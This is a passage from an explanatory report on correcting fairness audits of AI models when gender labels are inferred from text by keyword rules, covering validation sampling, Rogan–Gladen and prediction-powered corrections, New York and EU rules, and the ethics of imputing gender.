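| Logistic regression, three columns | 82.68% | 0.1200 |

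The least accurate classifier gave the best estimate of the gap, only 4% too high. The support vector machine was more accurate but overestimated the gap by 78%, so an auditor who chose between these two by accuracy would have got the worse estimate.

Six of the seven estimates of the gap are too large. With two groups, errors unrelated to the income model's predictions would shrink the gap, so these errors were probably related to the predictions. This is likely because the gender classifiers used much of the same information as the income model. One column has the values "Husband" and "Wife", so a classifier that uses it works partly like a keyword rule.

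Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the most accurate possible classifier can report a gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero. An example with 400 court judgments shows how:

| | Judgments | Contain "mother" |
|---|---|---|
| Women's, violation found | 100 | 50 |
| Men's, violation found | 100 | 50 |
| Women's, no violation found | 100 | 80 |
| Men's, no violation found | 100 | 20 |

Suppose a model predicts a violation whenever the text contains "mother". Its true-positive rate is then 50% for both women and men. If "mother" is the only clue to gender, the most accurate rule labels a judgment female when it contains the word and male otherwise, which is correct for 65% of the judgments. With these labels, the model appears to find every violation in the female group and none in the male group. Labels assigned by coin toss would be only 50% accurate, but on average they would give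 the correct gap of zero between the two true-positive rates.

The accuracy of the gender labels can also be misleading when labelling errors are unrelated to the predictions. Suppose the court found a violation in 200 women's judgments and 800 men's, and the true gap in true-positive rates is 10 points. A rule that finds all the women but also labels 100 men as women is 90% accurate, and it reduces the measured gap to 6.7 points. A rule that finds only 80 of the women and labels no men as women is 88% accurate, but it reduces the measured gap only to 8.7 points.

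Awasthi and colleagues show that the best classifier can be the one whose errors are split as unevenly as possible between women and men. In this example, a rule with 100 errors gives a gap of 8.9 points if all the errors are missed women, and 6.9 if half are missed women and half are men wrongly counted as women. But the uneven rule leaves only 100 judgments in the female group, which makes that group's rate less precise.

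### Random errors and keyword errors

Labelling errors can also change which of two models looks fairer. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) guessed the race of US criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset from their surnames. Some models had a disparity of about 0.02 with the guessed races and more than 0.10 with the true ones. The guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when decision trees were fairer.

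With two groups, random errors wouldn't be expected to reverse a ranking by demographic parity, because they shrink every model's gap by the same factor, which depends only on the labels. The reversal therefore suggests that the errors were related to the models' predictions. It doesn't prove this, because the metric averages over all pairs of groups, and when there are more than two, random errors that move people between groups can also change the ranking.

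Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in a measured disparity. The limit has two parts. The first comes from the labeller's mistakes and is proportional to the true disparity. The second comes from any link between those mistakes and the model's predictions, and is proportional to the model's average rate of predictions. The second part can be large even when there is no true disparity.

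The researchers advise trusting guessed labels only when the labeller is accurate and the true disparity is small. They derive this advice from the case where the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the predictions. For keyword rules, a small true disparity offers little protection, as the earlier family-case example shows.

Awasthi and colleagues write that labelling errors are likely to be unrelated to a model's predictions when the labeller makes mistakes at random, as some crowdworkers may, or when the labeller and the model use unrelated information. A keyword rule usually searches the same text that the model uses, so neither condition applies. An auditor of the European Court of Human Rights models could get closer to the second condition by taking applicants' titles from the introductions to judgments, which the models don't receive.

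Zhu and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no true labels. It combines three labellers whose mistakes are independent within each true group. With two groups, three labellers can produce eight combinations of labels, whose frequencies give seven independent equations. These are just enough to find seven unknowns: the share of women, and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The method solves these equations separately for each prediction, so it allows for differential error.

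The labellers don't need to be very accurate. In one test on COMPAS, an accuracy of 68.85% was enough, and Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage because poor guesses reveal less about individuals. But three keyword lists would probably not meet the independence condition. If a judgment mentions a male applicant's wife and mother, all three lists can label him as female, and the method would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

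An auditor who has a collection with known genders can measure how much the pattern of a keyword rule's errors matters. The auditor calculates the gap using the keyword labels, then reassigns the errors to randomly chosen documents, keeping the number of errors in each true group the same. The auditor repeats the random assignment many times and averages the resulting gaps. In the family-case example, the keyword labels give a gap of 23 points and the randomly placed errors give an average of about zero, so the pattern accounts for the whole gap.

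In Xin and colleagues' study of insurance premiums, the actual label errors widened the gap, although random errors would have narrowed it. Adding random errors to good labels is a common way to test whether an audit is robust, but here it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

In the job-postings study, too, the error depended partly on which remote jobs the language model missed. Such effects vary between corpora. An auditor who compares keyword errors with random errors in biographies will probably find little difference, but cannot infer from this how often "wife" or "mother" causes the same rule to assign the wrong gender in court judgments.

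## Checking and correcting keyword labels with a hand-coded sample

An auditor has to read part of an archive to find out how often a keyword rule goes wrong there. A few hundred documents can reveal the main problems and help correct the audit's results. Both uses depend on how the auditor picks the documents and on what coders record when they read and label them.

### Writing a guide for the coders

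The auditor first defines the target person in one sentence, such as "the person or people who lodged the complaint with the Court", and then writes a coding guide that lists what counts as evidence of that person's gender. A title or pronoun that refers to the applicant should count, but a spouse's gender shouldn't, because using it would repeat one of the keyword rule's mistakes. The auditor also needs to decide whether first names count, since coders who rely on them will label more documents but also guess more often.

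The guide also needs codes for documents that can't be labeled simply "woman" or "man", such as court judgments in cases brought by a company or by several applicants of different genders, and judgments that don't show the applicant's gender. Without these codes, coders will guess, and auditors will treat the guesses as the truth. Coders should also have more information than the keyword rule uses, such as the introductions to the European Court of Human Rights judgments.

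Two people should code each document independently, without knowing the keyword label or the audited model's prediction. Rafe and Das (2026) took similar precautions in *Counting the Uncounted*, a study of pregnancy. They searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports on car crashes for words such as "unborn" and "trimester", had an AI model read the matches, and had people check a sample. The coders saw only the text, in shuffled order. Two of them read the same 229 reports and reached opposite conclusions on five.

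The two coders' kappa was 0.944, but it covers only the 212 reports on which both gave a definite answer, so it leaves out many of the hard cases. The study lead settled the five conflicts using the written criteria. The researchers kept the coders' original answers, so the kappa still measures agreement between independent decisions.

### Why matched documents are not enough

The documents that the rule matched are the easiest to check, because each contains a word to look up. Checking only these gives the PPV but not the sensitivity. Suppose the running example has 10,000 judgments instead of 1,000, and the rule labels 3,000 of them female, 1,800 correctly. An auditor who reads a sample of the 3,000 will find a PPV of about 60%. The sample would look the same whether the rule missed 200 women's judgments, which makes its sensitivity 90% (1,800 out of 2,000), or missed 1,800, which makes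 it 50% (1,800 out of 3,600).

The auditor needs a random sample from each of the rule's categories. A rule with one keyword list sorts documents into matched and unmatched, while a rule with two lists may also leave an unidentified group. Chalkidis and colleagues had 3,306 unidentified training cases. Reading even a random 100 of them would show roughly how many came from companies, how many had several applicants, and how many concerned one woman or man whom the patterns had missed.

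The documents that a keyword search misses can be too rare to find by reading a few hundred unmatched ones at random. Rafe and Das's search matched 6,840 crash reports, and the AI model confirmed a pregnancy in 5,333 (78%). The model also classified 499,306 randomly chosen reports that the search hadn't matched, and people checked every report that the model classified as positive or borderline. The final estimate of 5,467 implies that the search missed about 130 reports, or one in every 40,000 unmatched reports. The estimate still leaves out any pregnancy that both the search and the model missed.

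### How many documents to read

The margin of error for a sensitivity estimate depends on how many truly female documents the sample contains. With 100 of them and a sensitivity of 0.90, it is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.059

or about 6 points. If women's judgments make up a fifth of the archive, the auditor has to code about 500 random judgments to get 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

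Sampling each category separately gives a good estimate of PPV, but the estimate of sensitivity may depend on very few documents. In the running example, 2.9% of unmatched judgments concern women, so a sample of 300 yields about nine. If the auditor finds nine, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. That means between 111 and 392 missed women among the 7,000 unmatched judgments, and a sensitivity between 82% and 94%.

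An auditor who samples each category separately also needs to weight the counts. Suppose the auditor codes 300 matched judgments and finds that 180 are women's, then codes 300 unmatched ones and finds that nine are women's. Adding up the unweighted counts gives a sensitivity of 180 out of 189 (95%) and a specificity of 291 out of 411 (71%). But each matched judgment in the sample represents 10 in the archive, and each unmatched one represents 23.3. With those weights, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 85%.

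To detect differential error, the auditor splits each category again by the model's prediction. For a rule with one list, this gives four cells, so sampling 150 judgments from each requires 600 in total. They would total about 970,000 words if they were as long as the training judgments on average, although a coder can stop reading once the applicant's gender is clear.

An audit of equalized odds also has to split the judgments by the Court's finding, which doubles the number of cells and may leave some too small to use. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* leaves groups with fewer than 25 people out of its comparisons, and an auditor could adopt a similar minimum.

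### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the rule's sensitivity and specificity, a formula can correct the apparent share of women. The previous analysis of group sizes gave the observed share as

*q* = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

*q* = π(Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp

and therefore

π = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With *q* = 0.30, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.85, the corrected share is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

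The correction needs properly weighted error rates. If the auditor used the unweighted 95% and 71% from the stratified sample, the formula would put women at 1% of the archive.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that the formula fails when Se + Sp equals 1, because the rule then labels women's and men's documents female at the same rate and the observed share is the same whatever the true share is. When the sum is close to 1, a small error in the observed share causes a large error in the corrected share. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.45, the denominator is 0.05, and a one-point error in the observed share moves the corrected share by 20 points. The same error moves it by 1.3 points in the running example.

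The formula can also give impossible results. Suppose an auditor takes the 90% and 85% rates from another archive, and the rule labels 10% of the new archive female. The corrected share is then −7%. With those rates, the rule would label at least 15% of any large archive female, so the rates can't be right for the new archive. Wrong error rates can also give a plausible share.

Small validation samples make the corrected share very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because the specificity comes from only 32 uninfected people. The original method for calculating a confidence interval also performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.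 Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both the main data and the validation data instead.

For rare groups, even a tiny false-positive rate can distort the count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content that makes up 0.1% of a platform. A labeller with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would give an estimate of 0.19%, and about half of the items it flagged would be false positives. An auditor trying to count non-binary applicants could have the same problem. Rafe and Das avoided it by applying the correction only to matched reports, where pregnancies are common, and estimating missed pregnancies separately.

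An auditor with a random hand-coded sample from the archive itself can use PPV and NPV instead:

π = *q*·PPV + (1 − *q*)(1 − NPV)

If the auditor codes 500 of the 10,000 judgments by hand, the margin of error is about 2.7 points with this formula and 4.2 with Rogan–Gladen. Simply counting the women in the hand-coded sample gives 3.5, so here Rogan–Gladen is worse than ignoring the keyword labels. Rogan–Gladen is most useful when the error rates come from another collection, but then the keyword rule must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both collections.

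### Correcting the gap between groups

If the rule's errors are unrelated to the model's predictions, the auditor can correct the observed gap by dividing it by PPV + NPV − 1. In the running example, dividing 5.7 points by 0.57 gives the true gap of 10 points.

With differential error, this correction can make the result worse. In the earlier example with family cases, the true gap is zero and the observed gap is 23 points. Dividing the observed gap by 0.57 increases it to 40 points.

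Edwards and colleagues describe a version of Rogan–Gladen that uses separate error rates for each group. They know the groups and correct the outcome. A keyword audit has the reverse problem, so the auditor applies the formula separately to judgments with and without a positive prediction:

| | Positive prediction | No positive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 500 | 500 |
| Labelled female | 198 (39.6%) | 102 (20.4%) |
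| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 73% | 97% |
| Corrected share of women | 20% | 20% |

Women therefore have 100 of the 500 positive predictions and 100 of the 500 others, a positive prediction rate of 50%. Men have 400 of each, also 50%, so the corrected gap is zero.

An auditor can use the same hand-coded sample for several audited models, because an applicant's gender doesn't depend on the model. The auditor still has to recalculate the error rates by prediction for each model, since those rates depend on its predictions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses a similar problem with language models that grade other models' answers. There, one set of error rates can in principle be used for every graded model, but only if the grader's accuracy stays the same across them.

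### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small hand-coded sample with many automatic labels, and doesn't require the automatic labels to be accurate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the hand-coded sample to measure how far the automatic labels shift a result, then subtract that shift. For a share, the estimate is

automatic share in the uncoded documents − (automatic share − true share) in the hand-coded sample

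Suppose the rule labels 30% of the uncoded judgments female. In a random sample of 500, it labels 32% female, while the coders find that 21.6% are women's. The rule overstates the share by 10.4 points in the sample, so subtracting 10.4 points from 30% gives an estimate of 19.6% for the archive.

The method is precise when the automatic and true labels rarely differ. The keyword rule in the running example isn't accurate enough to help much. Adding its labels to the hand-coded sample lowers the margin of error only from 3.5 points to about 3.3.

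*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the automatic labels. In the example, the estimate becomes 21.6% + λ(30% − 32%). Setting λ to 0 leaves out the automatic labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.57, which lowers the margin to 2.7 points, the same as using PPV and NPV.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning the sample. Using automatic labels reduces the number of hand-coded documents needed by a proportion equal to *R*², the squared correlation between the automatic and true labels. In the running example, *R*² is 0.43, so about 290 hand-coded judgments combined with the keyword labels are as informative as 500 hand-coded judgments alone.

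The basic method assumes that the hand-coded documents are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and that the auditor hasn't used them to design the rule. An auditor who adds "Mrs" to the keyword list after reading the sample violates the second assumption. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), which traces the method to an older formula from survey sampling, points to splitting the sample as a remedy, so that no document is used both to design the rule and to test it. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by letting a document's chance of being hand-coded depend on its known features, such as length.

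### Using the same idea for a gap

In a bias audit, the keyword label defines the groups being compared. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, extend a method that suits this case, which they call Predict-Then-Debias. Applied to a gap between groups, it gives

corrected gap = keyword gap in the uncoded documents + (true gap − keyword gap) in the hand-coded sample

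Suppose the keyword labels give a 23-point gap in the uncoded family-case archive. In the hand-coded sample, the gap is 25 points with the keyword labels and 3 points with the coders' labels. Adding the difference between the two sample gaps gives a corrected archive gap of 23 + (3 − 25), or 1 point. This calculation works only if each gap keeps its plus or minus sign.

This works for differential error too, since it makes no assumption about why the labels are wrong. Kluger and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples regardless of how accurate the automatic labels are. The intervals also work with a stratified sample, such as one with extra judgments from the female group. They calculate the intervals by bootstrapping, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* considers unreliable for extremely small samples, so nine women's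 judgments would be too few.

Even a valid correction can be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the model predicts a violation in about half of each group's judgments. With 500 randomly chosen judgments, 100 of them women's, hand labels alone give the gap between the groups' predicted violation rates to within 11 percentage points. Adding the keyword labels reduces this margin to about 8 points, if their errors are unrelated to the predictions. A margin of 5 points would require about 2,400 hand-coded judgments without the keyword labels and 1,400 with them.

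*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) develops a related method for fairness audits. In two medical audits, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half compared with using hand labels alone. It assumes that the auditor knows everyone's group but has the true outcome for only a few people, the reverse of the usual keyword audit. It would suit an archive with official records of each applicant's sex but no record of which cases the applicant won.

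### Design-based supervised learning

Stratified sampling is also central to design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who analyse large text collections. The researcher must know each document's chance of being selected for hand coding, and that chance must be above zero. A researcher who never samples unidentified documents, or skips the long ones, breaks the second condition.

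The method first estimates a probability, *g*, that a document belongs to the group. If the document had a chance *s* of selection and the coders read it, its adjusted value is

*g* + (true label − *g*) / *s*

where the true label is 1 for a woman's document and 0 otherwise. An uncoded document keeps the value *g*. Suppose *g* is 0.6 for matched judgments and the auditor codes one in ten of them. A coded judgment has a value of 4.6 if it is a woman's and −5.4 if it is not. These numbers mean nothing for a single judgment, but their average corrects the total. If only half the matched judgments are really women's, the coded ones average −0.4, and the average over all of them is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

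In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but without correction the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction method on real datasets, using 100 hand labels each. For misinformation, a language model's labels were 77.6% accurate and gave shares that were off by 9.0 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. For toxic language, the automatic labels were only 56.6% accurate, and using them did no harm but barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points with the hand labels alone to 4.9.

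The researchers designed the method for labels that are the outcome of an analysis, and they say that cases where text supplies an explanatory variable are outside its scope. An auditor can still use it to estimate a simple gap between women's and men's rates of positive predictions. The women's rate is the share of all judgments that are women's with a positive prediction, divided by the share of all judgments that are women's. Both shares are averages of labels, which the method can correct.

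### When two automatic methods agree

If an auditor compares the keyword rule with a language model instead of hand coding a sample, agreement between the two doesn't show that both are right. They may make the same mistakes, as overlapping keyword lists can.

Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose the 10,000 judgments include 2,000 women's, of which the rule finds 1,800 and the language model 1,900. If they miss judgments independently, 1,710 appear in both sets of results, and the estimated total is 1,800 × 1,900 / 1,710 = 2,000. If they mostly miss the same judgments and the overlap is 1,790, the estimate falls to 1,911, which is 89 too low. Rafe and Das, who discuss using this method to estimate undercounted crashes, list independence as one of the two assumptions that fail most often.

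Reading the documents on which the two methods disagree is still a quick way to find errors, but it misses the errors they share. The hand-coded sample must therefore also include documents on which they agree.

### Official records and self-reports

A survey of the people concerned would avoid inferring gender from text, as would the Court's application forms. For an audit about gender identity, a self-report is also better evidence than hand coding.

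An auditor who can't ask everyone their gender could ask a random sample and use the answers in place of hand-coded labels. Prediction-powered inference could then combine these answers with keyword labels for the rest. But refusals can make the sample unrepresentative, and adjusting for features such as country or type of case may not correct this.

### New York's ban and the EU's conditions

New York City doesn't allow inferred gender in the bias audits it requires for automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that employers may not impute demographic information or use software to infer it. The ban on imputing isn't limited to software, so it seems to rule out a human coder's guess from a CV too. The audit must rely on data from the tool's actual use, which can include other employers' data. If there is too little of this data for a statistically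 significant audit, the auditor can use test data but must explain where it came from.

DCWP sets no other requirements for test data. *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a commentary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that it is unclear how employers could create such data if they are not allowed to infer demographics. The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it doesn't prevent researchers from labelling court judgments.

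The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under certain conditions, a new Article 4a allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The previous rule applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems.

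Special categories of data include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender, so a record that an applicant is a woman falls under ordinary data protection law. An auditor who also records that a male applicant has a husband may reveal his sexual orientation. The special-category rules also matter for audits of ethnicity, such as the one by El Kacemi and colleagues.

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions. For example, it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and it must restrict access and document why it uses the data. Other parties may not access the data, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor could still publish the word list and the error rates,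 but others couldn't recheck the individual labels.

In their January 2026 comments on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity requirement and clearly limiting the scope, according to the National Law Review.

### Assigning gender without asking

Some people object to the labelling itself, because the auditor assigns a gender to someone who never agreed to it and may identify differently. A rule with only male and female keyword lists misgenders every non-binary person it labels. High agreement with hand coders doesn't answer the objection, because the coders didn't ask people how they identify either. If 1% of applicants are non-binary, a rule could misgender all of them and still be 99% accurate.

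But if nobody records gender in any form, an audit can't show whether a system treats women worse than men. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* distinguishes in its title between predicting gender and using imputed gender for measurement. The statistical corrections above fit the second use, since they estimate shares and gaps, and the auditor can delete the individual labels afterwards. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, calls for guidelines on demographic inference that respect privacy while allowing work on fairness.

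Hand coding poses a privacy risk because people have to read the documents. Rafe and Das found that 37% of the crash reports in their coders' sample still contained a name, address or other identifier after two rounds of automatic redaction. They kept those reports in the sample but gave them only to named coders under a data agreement. Dropping them would have biased the error rates, because longer reports tend to contain both more identifiers and more detail about a pregnancy. A smaller sample would expose fewer people's information but make the corrected results less precise.

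The objection is more serious for some documents than for others. A published judgment that calls the applicant "Mr" already describes him as a man, and counting that description does little further harm if the audit reports it as a description and not as his identity. But when job applicants have chosen not to state their gender, an auditor who infers it from their CVs overrides that choice.
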